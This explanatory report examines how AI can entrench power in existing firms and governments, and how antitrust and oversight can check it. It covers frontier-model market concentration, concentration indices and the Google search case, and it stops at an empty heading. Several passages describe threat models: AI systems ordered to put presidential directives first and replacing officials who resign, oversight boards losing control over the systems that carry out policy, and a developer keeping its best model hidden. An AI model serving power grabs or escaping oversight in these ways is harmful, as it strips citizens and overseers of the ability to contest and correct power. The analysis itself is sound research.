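# How AI can concentrate power in existing institutions, and when antitrust and oversight can check it

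## How AI strengthens institutions that already hold power, and what antitrust and oversight do

Artificial intelligence (AI) can strengthen a company or government that is already powerful. For example, a firm that runs the most popular search engine adds an AI assistant to it, or a welfare ministry uses a model to select which claims its staff investigate. Such changes involve no coup and often break no law, but they let the institution do more and leave its rivals, customers or citizens with less say. Societies faced this kind of growth long before AI, and their two standard responses are competition law, which Americans call antitrust, and oversight, meaning review by a body that can demand information and impose consequences, such as a court or a regulator.

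### Power, concentration and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours", even when others resist. Their definition draws on the sociologist Max Weber and includes money, armed force, legal authority and control over what people know. Power concentration means that one actor or a small group holds a growing share of that ability. It comes in degrees, and power is already quite concentrated. In *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but that no single company earns as much as one percent of global GDP.

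Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where AI helps one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. Entrenched means self-reinforcing, so that others can no longer contest or reverse it.

An actor can gain power from having better models than anyone else, chips and data centres that others lack, or another asset that makes the same AI more useful to it. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus. Established institutions gain most from such assets because they already have the police forces, customer lists and sales channels. The resulting disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (affecting what people can find out and believe).

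In their account, AI can entrench existing power in several ways. Heads of state have always needed generals and senior officials, and chief executives have needed boards and managers. Any of these people can challenge the leader, but AI could take over their work. Ordinary people lose leverage once nobody needs their labour. A self-reinforcing lead in AI shuts out the foreign or commercial rivals whose pressure used to bring about changes of leadership. Values built into AI systems can outlast the leader who chose them. A society may also come to depend on a system for which no alternative remains.

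Dependence is a weaker condition than entrenchment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate decisions to AI may still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A practical test for entrenchment is therefore who could still undo the arrangement, and how. The cases from 2025 and 2026 fall short of the extreme definition of entrenchment, but its three parts are still useful for assessing them. A regulator who steps in while a company is still acquiring power faces an institution that others can contest, which is no longer true after entrenchment.

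### Three routes, and the blurred line between them

This section covers how AI can help companies and governments do more of what they already do, and when that added power leads to a seizure or makes other institutions irrelevant. Someone could use AI to seize an institution, for example by commanding automated military forces in a coup. An actor could also grow so rich that parliaments and courts continue to operate but have little influence.

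Hadshar's profile covers power grabs, economic forces that let the very rich bypass institutions, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on and coordinate. In a separate note on the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, she writes that the field has no consensus yet on which of these to fear most. Some people worry about the head of an AI company, some about a head of state, and others about incentives that favour a few people who never set out to gain power.

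Hadshar uses an invented company, Apex AI, to illustrate how one route to concentrated power can lead to another. Fearing China, the US government merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's data analysis and AI advisers. Later the president proposes to block a merger that would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models from the council's own systems predict collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The scenario is stylised fiction, but it shows a plausible weakness in oversight, because the officials who would have to stop the merger get their advice from the company that wants it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar sketches a similar ending, in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a small group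 of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

### Four ways in which AI adds to existing power

Every large institution depends on people who could refuse to cooperate. Governments need soldiers, tax officials and judges, and companies need engineers and managers. These people can strike, resign, leak documents or deliberately work slowly, so leaders have to keep them at least partly willing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, notes that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. As AI systems take over the work, leaders need fewer people and each refusal matters less, until refusing has no effect. The report describes a scenario in which a popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch, with instructions to prioritise presidential directives. When officials resign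 in protest, the president replaces them with more AI systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a government cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its army and police, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. This constraint doesn't apply to robots, which aren't recruited from any population. That doesn't make AI systems loyal by default to whoever commands them. Forethought expects strong pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the military, and worries mainly about systems that are ordered to obey both the law and the head of state without being told which comes first.

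AI also strengthens those who control scarce inputs and distribution, and companies benefit from this more than governments do. AI needs advanced chips, data centres, electricity, data and a great deal of money, and then a way to reach users. A few firms dominate several layers of this supply chain. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A cloud company that sells its own AI model and also rents computing power to start-ups with competing models can raise their prices or serve its own model first. The start-ups have few alternatives, so they pay, and their payments help finance the next data centre. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, treats this mechanism as central to how AI concentrates power in its report *Artificial Power*. It describes AI as "fundamentally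 about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

Wider access to AI models does less to spread power than one might expect. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* argues that although anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models, running them at scale still depends on the same few chip makers and data-centre owners. Stead and Hobbs also think a developer could offer its AI to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic gain.

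Information is a third source of strength. An institution that wants to act against people first has to find them. That used to take informants, inspectors and clerks, so states and employers had to choose whom to watch. With AI, they can search records on everyone with few staff, identify those likely to cheat, quit or protest, and act before they have organised. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with sufficiently advanced systems could predict and shut down unrest before it puts any real pressure on the government. Institutions can also exert control through the systems that choose what people read and the AI advisers they consult. Hadshar notes that an adviser could favour the company that built it simply because no one thought carefully about how its training might skew it.

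*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) gives a modest example of AI adding to an institution's power over individuals. A fraud-detection system at the UK Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims. The system gave the department a new way to scrutinize claimants, but they had no meaningful way to contest the results because front-line staff relied on the same opaque outputs. Public criticism eventually made the department pause parts of the system.

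The last mechanism, a change in where governments get their money, is the slowest and most speculative. Most governments depend on taxes on people's work. This gives them a selfish reason to build schools, keep courts honest and listen to complaints, because healthier and better-educated citizens pay more tax. If AI does most of the work, the revenue will come from AI companies instead, and governments will no longer recover what they spend on citizens or gain financially from concessions to them. The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, compares this with the "resource curse" of states that depend on oil or minerals, and proposes corporate taxes' share of government revenue as a rough indicator. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 percent across members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. The series predicts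 that governments will lose interest in their citizens as the corporate tax share rises towards Saudi Arabia's oil share.

The oil states used as a comparison for AI have turned out very differently from one another. The Intelligence Curse cites work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats rulers faced, since those who feared revolt built welfare states. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI usage, is therefore wrong to list Oman among states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty. The error doesn't undermine its advice that governments pass such taxes early,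 while they still have a reason to.

Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, is the usual counterexample. It had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and an active press before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth over 1.7 trillion dollars. The Intelligence Curse also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, much depends on how strong a country's checks are when the money arrives. The Intelligence Curse predicts that AI will be a harder test, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it.

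These mechanisms also reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies that use economic power to shape policy and public opinion, then use the friendlier policy to gain more economic power. If a check limits only one mechanism, another may undo its effect.

### Two objections to this picture

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems have become centres of power themselves, not only tools that institutions use. They call these systems a fourth kind of societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises. Under their functional test, an entity counts as an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around its operations, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. On this view, a bank that freezes an account because a fraud model flagged it is responding to another actor. The claim doesn't require AI to be conscious,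 just as company law treats a corporation as a person without assuming it has a mind. They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of data and information systems), narrative (shaping how people interpret facts), authoritative and physical. They think AI is currently strongest in the epistemic and narrative kinds.

Some of the cases that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite fit poorly with this view. In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, and it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government dropped it and went back to teachers' assessments. Amazon scrapped a hiring tool that had learned to downgrade CVs containing the word "women's". In both cases the institution that deployed the system could also withdraw it, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe AI's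 legitimacy as entirely borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it. It also matters for antitrust and oversight that a judge can give orders to a ministry or a company but not to a model. Their view is stronger where an institution has rebuilt its procedures around a system and can no longer work without it, because the institution's nominal control may then mean little.

The other objection is that power may stay dispersed by default. Hadshar, who worries that it won't, gives several reasons it might. AI capabilities may level off. Automated AI research may give the leading developer only a small head start. If running models well comes to matter more than spending heavily to train them, many more companies could compete at the frontier, the highest level of general capability at the time. Ambitious people may avoid relying on AI systems for fear that the systems won't reliably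 do what their owners want. People who hold power today, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it, so ordinary regulation may be enough.

That last argument is partly a prediction that the existing checks will work, so it is only as reliable as those checks. Hadshar herself says it depends on people being able to tell what is going on.

### What antitrust does

Antitrust law governs how businesses compete. In the United States, it rests on the Sherman Act of 1890, the Clayton Act of 1914, and the 1914 act that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC and the Department of Justice enforce antitrust law. As the FTC explains, the statutes ban unlawful mergers and business practices in general terms and leave courts to decide, case by case, what is illegal. This general wording has let judges apply the laws to digital markets, but it also makes cases long and their outcomes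 hard to predict.

One branch of antitrust law deals with agreements between companies. The Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban most commerce, since even two people forming a partnership restrain trade in some sense. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, according to an FTC fact sheet. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Under the per se rule, they condemn a few kinds, such as plain price-fixing between competitors, without this weighing. The European Union has a similar rule in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The European Commission, which enforces it, describes cartels as the most flagrant violation.

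A second branch deals with single companies that dominate a market. American law prohibits monopolisation, and Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits abuse of a dominant position, for example through unfair prices or limits on production. Size alone is legal under both, even when a company wins nearly all customers with a better product. The offence lies in how a company gains or protects its position. In AI cases the usual accusation is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of an input, a customer base or a distribution channel that they need. The cloud company that squeezes its start-up customers might face that accusation.

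Merger control lets antitrust authorities step in before any harm occurs. US law requires companies to notify the government before large mergers and acquisitions, and the Department of Justice and FTC's *Merger Guidelines* set out how the two agencies investigate them. Officials have to predict what a market would look like with and without the deal, which is hard when the market is only a few years old.

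State attorneys general and private parties can take a powerful company to court even if the federal government loses interest in it. Most American states have their own antitrust laws, which their attorneys general enforce. Private parties can sue for three times the damage they suffered, according to another FTC fact sheet.

A court that finds a violation can order a structural remedy, such as a forced sale or a break-up, or a behavioural remedy, such as a ban on exclusive contracts or a duty to share data with rivals. Behavioural remedies require years of supervision, whereas a sale happens once. Because lawsuits take so long, some legislators have added *ex ante* rules, which bind powerful companies before anyone proves a violation. The EU's Digital Markets Act is the best-known example.

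Antitrust law deals with competition in markets, so it doesn't stop a company from gaining political influence in ways that harm no competitor, or a ministry from building a better system for watching citizens.

### What oversight does

Oversight by courts, legislatures, auditors and regulators covers much of what antitrust leaves out, including the conduct of governments. Courts can compel testimony and documents and strike down decisions, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case. Legislatures write the laws, control budgets and can summon officials or executives to answer questions. In many countries, though, the governing party also controls the legislative majority that would have to question them. Auditors examine records and publish their findings, but usually depend on a legislature or the press to act on them. Regulators can inspect, license and fine within the limits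 of their statute. A regulator or competition authority is an independent enforcer when the government cannot dismiss its leaders merely because it dislikes their decisions.

Enterprises can also influence the state. In a table of checks between their four actors, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that enterprises can lobby, donate to politicians, capture the regulator, and own infrastructure the state relies on, such as cloud computing. A regulator may therefore have to police a company whose servers it rents.

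AI can make oversight harder because an investigator can question a human official about a decision, but may need other models to make sense of a decision that came out of a chain of models. Kulveit and colleagues fear that oversight boards could continue to exist formally while losing real control over the systems that carry out policy. Forethought wants technical staff in the legislature as well as the executive, so that the executive does not hold all the expertise. For AI systems that governments deploy in emergencies, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest automatic expiry dates and independent boards with the power to withdraw permission. An expiry date means the government has to argue for keeping a system, rather than citizens having to argue for its removal.

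### Five questions for judging a check

The same five questions apply to antitrust suits, merger reviews, court rulings and audits, although these procedures have little in common.

1. Can the people who run the check see the conduct? A merger above a certain size comes with a compulsory filing. A model that a company uses only inside its own offices may leave no public trace.

2. Does the law reach it? Conduct can add to an institution's power and be perfectly legal, as when a dominant company improves its product or a government tightens surveillance under a statute that permits it.

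3. Do they act in time? A judgment that arrives after rivals have closed down, or after a ministry has dismissed the staff who could do the work without the system, may change very little.

4. Are they independent of the institution they check, and of anyone who profits from its growth? Protection from dismissal is part of this. So are budgets, expertise and the source of the overseer's own technology.

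5. Can the remedy work without handing the power to someone else? Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to grab power and easier for officials to do so. A forced sale raises the same problem if the only buyer who can afford the business is another giant.

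## The market for frontier models: does it tend towards monopoly?

A company has to spend heavily on training a frontier model before the model earns anything. If that cost keeps rising, fewer companies will be able to pay it, and the rest could set the terms on which everyone else uses AI. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether the market is heading that way, partly because they look at different layers of the AI supply chain. The market for models looks quite different from the market for the chips that run them.

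### Why the number of developers might shrink

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that the market tends towards concentration because of its cost structure. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of text, costs the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a billion. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as reading medical records, costs much less, and each answer after that is cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about one dollar for 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), close to its own estimated cost.

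A developer with many customers can spread the cost of training a model across them. It can also sell one model in many industries, because the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday or answer a health question. Economists call these advantages economies of scale and of scope. Training costs also keep growing. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Developers kept paying because they could use "scaling laws", regularities found in earlier models, to predict roughly how much better a model would get with more computing power.

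If training costs grow faster than profits, a market can come to support fewer companies even as it grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that all frontier developers together make a gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the models) of $60 billion on one generation of models, and that training one such model costs $10 billion. If the companies share the profit equally, at most six can recover their training costs. Suppose the total profit then doubles with each generation while the training cost grows by a factor of 2.5. After three generations, the total profit is $480 billion (60 × 2³) and the training cost is about $156 billion (10 × 2.5³), so the market supports only three companies. If profit instead grew by a factor of 2.5 and the training cost doubled, the market would support eleven.

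Korinek and Vipra leave open whether the cost of frontier models will grow faster than the market for them. If it does, the market moves towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two could.

The example also assumes a fixed profit pool, but competition shrinks it. When products are nearly interchangeable, customers pick the cheaper one, and sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the model market was close to it in November 2024. In side-by-side comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the runner-up only about 55 percent of the time, and prices hardly covered running costs. Low prices benefit customers but leave little to pay for training. Companies may accept the losses because they hope to be among the few survivors.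 Many digital platforms went through such a phase in the early 2000s, and the survivors then earned monopoly profits.

Several feedback effects could help a leader stay ahead. People tend to stick with their current assistant, and their conversations supply training data. Korinek and Vipra consider the data effect weaker than on a social network, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can favour companies that are behind if extra data loses its value quickly enough. They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", which social networks never had, in which a developer with the best internal model can use it to write code and run research for the next one. The developer can pull further ahead this way even without customers or low prices, provided that progress doesn't become harder too fast.

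Their last argument concerns vertical integration, where one company works at several layers of the supply chain. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and puts them into Gmail. Such a company may serve customers more cheaply, because it adds one profit margin where separate suppliers would each add their own. It may also shut out rivals. Korinek and Vipra note that data-rich companies train models on data from their own platforms while blocking other developers' data-collecting programs. They think the rising cost of training also explains why some start-ups gave up their independence. In March 2024, for instance, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence.

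In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi report that many competition officials admitted to them that their agencies had missed or underrated the forces that made Google, Meta and Amazon dominant. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that it is far easier to keep a market contestable (open to newcomers who can threaten the leader) than to make it contestable again.

### Why it might not

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and producing answers is cheap, but argue that airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs, and several companies can share those markets. A market is formally a natural monopoly if one company can produce the total quantity Q for less than two companies splitting it, or C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). In practice, this depends on how large the fixed cost is compared with demand. Goldstein and Salib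 put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of running OpenAI's models at around $5 billion, and its 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. By the arithmetic of the invented example, the remaining $8 billion would pay for eight such training runs from OpenAI's customers alone.

That comparison somewhat understates the industry's costs, because it counts a single training run and leaves out research, staff and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies are losing a lot of money, but attribute the losses to investment in growth.

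Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that companies can follow close behind the leaders for a fraction of the leaders' budget. Performance rises with computing power according to a power law, under which doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power, so a company with far less of it can still come close to the frontier. Training also gets cheaper as methods improve. By one estimate they cite, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. They compare this with the railway monopolies of the 19th century. If the price of laying track had halved every eight months, a competitor could have waited a few years, built the same line for much less and undercut the first company.

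Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in late 2024 reported training a model better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million, when GPT-4 had cost over $100 million. Barnett (2026), who also opposes early antitrust action, argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that entering the market still takes a great deal of capital, citing industry analyses that put DeepSeek's total development and infrastructure costs at about $500 million. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had such extra costs too, and that once someone has done the research, others can repeat the result for about $5 million. Both points can be true, because copying a known result can be cheap even if it is expensive to build an organisation that can keep doing it with each new generation of models.

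Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with social networks. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. Since then the main method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress depends on engineers who can build good virtual environments for this practice, and user data hardly matters. This considerably weakens the argument from data, but not the argument from the intelligence feedback loop. It may even strengthen the latter, since a capable model can help build the environments in which its successor trains.

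Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power may be useful. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in 2025, showed that companies innovate most when competition forces them to improve but still lets them profit from the improvement. A developer that earns high profits for some months, until followers catch up, comes close to that ideal. Goldstein and Salib would therefore leave the model market alone for now. They especially oppose treating it like an electricity utility, with a regulator setting price and quality, because nobody can predict which technical approach will win.

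A competitive market could still contain very powerful companies. In a scenario that Goldstein and Salib call plausible, the world economy grows to $672 trillion by 2045, and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue, with profit margins of about one percent. None of them has market power in the economist's sense, because none can raise its price without losing its customers. But each would have fifteen times Walmart's present revenue, and much of the economy would run on its systems, which is a kind of power that antitrust law does little to address.

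Barnett's own argument concerns partnerships between large technology companies and model developers. Regulators fear "leverage", the use of a strong position in one market to gain one in another. Chicago school economists objected decades ago that a monopolist gains nothing by forcing buyers of its main product to take a second one. It can already charge the full monopoly price for the first, and buyers will pay less for it if they must also take the second. Barnett accepts an exception where tying two products keeps an equally efficient rival from reaching customers, as American courts found Microsoft did by bundling its web browser with Windows in the 1990s.

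Barnett doesn't think the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI fits that exception. The deal combined Microsoft's money and data centres with OpenAI's research, and without it OpenAI might still be a little-known start-up. Microsoft also gradually lost the exclusivity that worried regulators. In January 2025 its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models became a right of first refusal, in June OpenAI signed cloud contracts with Google and CoreWeave, and in October the right of first refusal ended. Korinek and Vipra had warned in 2024 that Microsoft could use its position to stifle OpenAI, but events have since favoured Barnett's view of this partnership.

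Barnett's article is less convincing when it describes the history of digital markets as a series of sudden changes in leadership. The iPhone and Google's Android took the mobile phone market from Nokia, BlackBerry and Palm within a few years, but Apple and Google still lead it. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a study of 209 failed platforms, most of which had lasted only about five years, and ask why the five largest technology companies have lasted so much longer.

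The White House shares Barnett's view. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, as saying at an antitrust event on 26 March that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now". He said at least five frontier labs overtake one another on some benchmark every week.

### How to measure concentration

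The number of labs doesn't show how large each one is. Competition authorities and economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. Five equal labs score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Five labs with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850, because squaring gives large companies extra weight. That is about the score of three and a half equal labs (10,000 / 2,850 ≈ 3.5). A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so if the labs with 15 and 10 percent merged, it would rise by 300 points.

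The index describes the market at one moment, which is a drawback when the ranking changes within weeks. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes a dashboard that tracks market power alongside the entry and growth of new firms, innovation, changes in market position, ease of switching and access to important inputs. The weight of each measure would vary with the technology and over time. Such a dashboard suits AI better than a single number, although a court may find it harder to apply.

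### What prices and rankings show

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, so a stronger model at an unchanged price counts as a price cut. The adjusted price fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year. Over the same period, the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47.

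Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem. Running a model of a given quality has become much cheaper, and even a monopolist would pass on part of that saving. The index also measures the price per token, while customers care about the price of a finished job. The OECD points out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but an agent needs ten times as many tokens for a job, the job costs twice as much.

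Turnover among the leading models is better evidence about monopoly, because a secure monopolist would not keep losing its lead. The OECD looks at which models offer the best quality at a given price, and finds that a model usually stays in that group for only a few months. The number of developers with at least one model in the group rose from two to eight in three years.

The top-ranked developer also changed in autumn 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 less than two weeks later, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). The firm ranked Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

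Followers have also stayed close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Goldstein and Salib's claim that near-frontier models trail by about six months has therefore held up well. A company that charged monopoly prices for a model in December 2026 would have only months before customers could download one about as good.

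All of this is consistent with Korinek and Vipra's account, which begins with a period of fierce competition and losses. A better test is whether the number of leading companies falls as training costs rise, and so far it hasn't. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI. A few months later, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), they judged that OpenAI and Google were well ahead and forecast a two-tier market, with a few powerful firms at the frontier and strong competition behind them. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the top four were nearly level.

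The two-tier forecast still describes the market fairly well, though the upper tier has proved larger and less stable than predicted. Its size also depends on investors, who have been covering developers' losses. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts put the figure for 2026 at $660 billion. If outside investors stop covering the losses, independent developers will run short of money well before companies that can pay for training out of advertising or cloud profits. Fast followers add to the financial strain by shortening the time a leader has to earn back what it spent.

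Rankings like these cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer that gained a lead through the intelligence feedback loop could keep its best system for internal use, and the rankings would still show a close race.

### Who pays if AI stays expensive

High AI prices could also hurt people who never buy AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies this with a model of a small country that imports AI from one foreign supplier. The country has two sectors, neither of which trades with the outside world. In the traditional sector, firms employ skilled and unskilled workers. In the other sector, many firms sell slightly different products, and each adopts AI either fully or not at all. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers. These workers move to the traditional sector, where each additional worker adds less output than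 the one before, so their wages fall.

The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm. An adopting firm's cost per unit is m = s·w + p, where s is the skilled labour it still needs, w is the skilled wage and p is the usage fee. Firms set their prices a fixed percentage above this cost, so a higher usage fee raises consumer prices. The access fee reduces the number of firms, N = k·Y/(F + φ), where Y is national income, F is a domestic licence fee, φ is the access fee and k is a constant. At a given national income, an access fee as large as the licence fee halves the number of firms, which leaves customers with fewer products to choose from. Both fees also change national income, because they go abroad.

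The supplier can raise its fees until firms would do just as well without AI. Displaced workers accept lower wages, which makes human labour cheaper and somewhat reduces the most the supplier can charge.

A hypothetical example illustrates what Athey and Scott Morton mean by "double harm". Suppose a worker who earned 100 loses that job to AI and finds another that pays 80. Half of the worker's spending goes on products from the automated sector. If AI is cheap and prices in that sector fall by 30 percent, the same shopping costs 85 instead of 100. The wage of 80 then buys as much as 94 did before, which still leaves the worker worse off. If the AI supplier then raises its fees enough to cancel the price cut, the wage buys only what 80 did before.

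Here, a higher price for AI doesn't help this worker, because firms that have adopted AI keep using it until the fees reach the ceiling. In many economic models it would help, because firms would use less of the new technology and hire people back. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, come closer to the usual view. They find that an AI company that cares about labour market stability should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially when its product may displace people on low incomes. The two papers differ partly over timing. A high price can protect jobs that firms haven't automated yet, but it does little for people who have already lost theirs.

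Athey and Scott Morton's assumptions fit some countries better than others. Most countries do import AI, since the United States and China produce nearly all leading models. For the United States, the argument works only if the profits reach a small group and hardly circulate in the rest of the economy. All-or-nothing adoption is a strong assumption too, because many firms automate some tasks and keep people for others. The result also depends on how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other in the traditional sector. If they can't do so easily, unskilled wages may even rise with the fees, though prices rise as well.

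A regulator who wanted to prevent double harm would have to watch both the usage fee and the access fee, because a supplier can raise the access fee if its usage fee is capped. Athey and Scott Morton add that lower AI prices are not enough, because displaced workers also need productive jobs elsewhere, for example in health care or teaching.

### Where the concentration is

Athey and Scott Morton's model assumes a single supplier, whereas several developers compete in today's market for AI models. But they also note that one bottleneck anywhere in the supply chain can keep final prices high. The available data on market shares are incomplete, and most are three years old. The table gives the lowest Herfindahl-Hirschman index consistent with the shares listed.

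| Layer | Shares | Index, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (graphics processors, or GPUs) | Nvidia 90% (2023) | 8,100 | OECD |
| Cloud computing | Three largest providers 74% together (2023) | 1,825 | OECD |
| Spending on generative AI, by developer of the model | OpenAI 69%, Google 7% (2023) | 4,810 | Korinek and Vipra |
| Chatbots in the United States | ChatGPT about 75% (December 2025) | 5,625 | Barnett |

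Chips are by far the most concentrated layer. The figure for Nvidia leaves out other types of chips, such as those Google designs for itself, and Goldstein and Salib mention that AMD and Intel are also trying to enter the market. New chip makers face long development times, and customers have built their software around Nvidia's products. Competition authorities look closely at the companies Nvidia buys because of its position in the market. Goldstein and Salib take no position on how chips and cloud computing will develop, so their case against a natural monopoly covers only models.

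Cloud computing is an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with one another, but each also develops models or has invested in companies that do. Independent developers therefore rent computing power from their rivals. Even competition from open-weight models depends partly on these companies, since the best American open-weight model comes from Amazon.

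The 69 percent share for models in the table combines OpenAI's own sales (39 percent) with Microsoft's sales using OpenAI's models (30 percent). Treating Microsoft as a separate seller would lower the minimum from 4,810 to 2,470. The figures also date from when OpenAI had a clear technical lead, which it has since lost. A handful of developers now compete on quality and price at the frontier, and many more compete slightly behind it.

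In consumer chatbots, by contrast, ChatGPT held about three quarters of the American market at the end of 2025, although several rivals had models of similar quality. Habit probably accounts for much of that share, and it protects OpenAI even when another company has the better model. The rivals best placed to overcome it are companies that can offer an assistant to the billions of people already using their other products, which is why competition authorities took up the question of access to WhatsApp.

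## Google search: a monopoly case overtaken by AI

Habit keeps people on Google's search engine, but Google also paid phone makers and browser developers to make it the engine people got used to. The US government challenged those deals in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a judge found them illegal in 2024. By the time he chose remedies in 2025, chatbots had given him reason both to extend his order to AI and to impose milder remedies on Google.

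### From the complaint to the appeals

The Department of Justice and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020, and a larger group led by Colorado followed in December. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington heard the evidence without a jury in a nine-week trial that began in September 2023. In August 2024 he ruled that "Google is a monopolist", according to the Department of Justice (2025). He found that Google had broken the Sherman Act by using exclusive contracts to protect its position in two markets, general search engines and the text advertisements that run with search results.

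A second trial in 2025 dealt only with remedies. Mehta published his decision on 2 September and the final judgment on 5 December. Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported. On 3 February the department and the states also appealed, seeking tougher remedies.

Both appeals are now before the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The two sides jointly asked it to hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). A decision is unlikely before 2027.

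### How default payments kept rivals small

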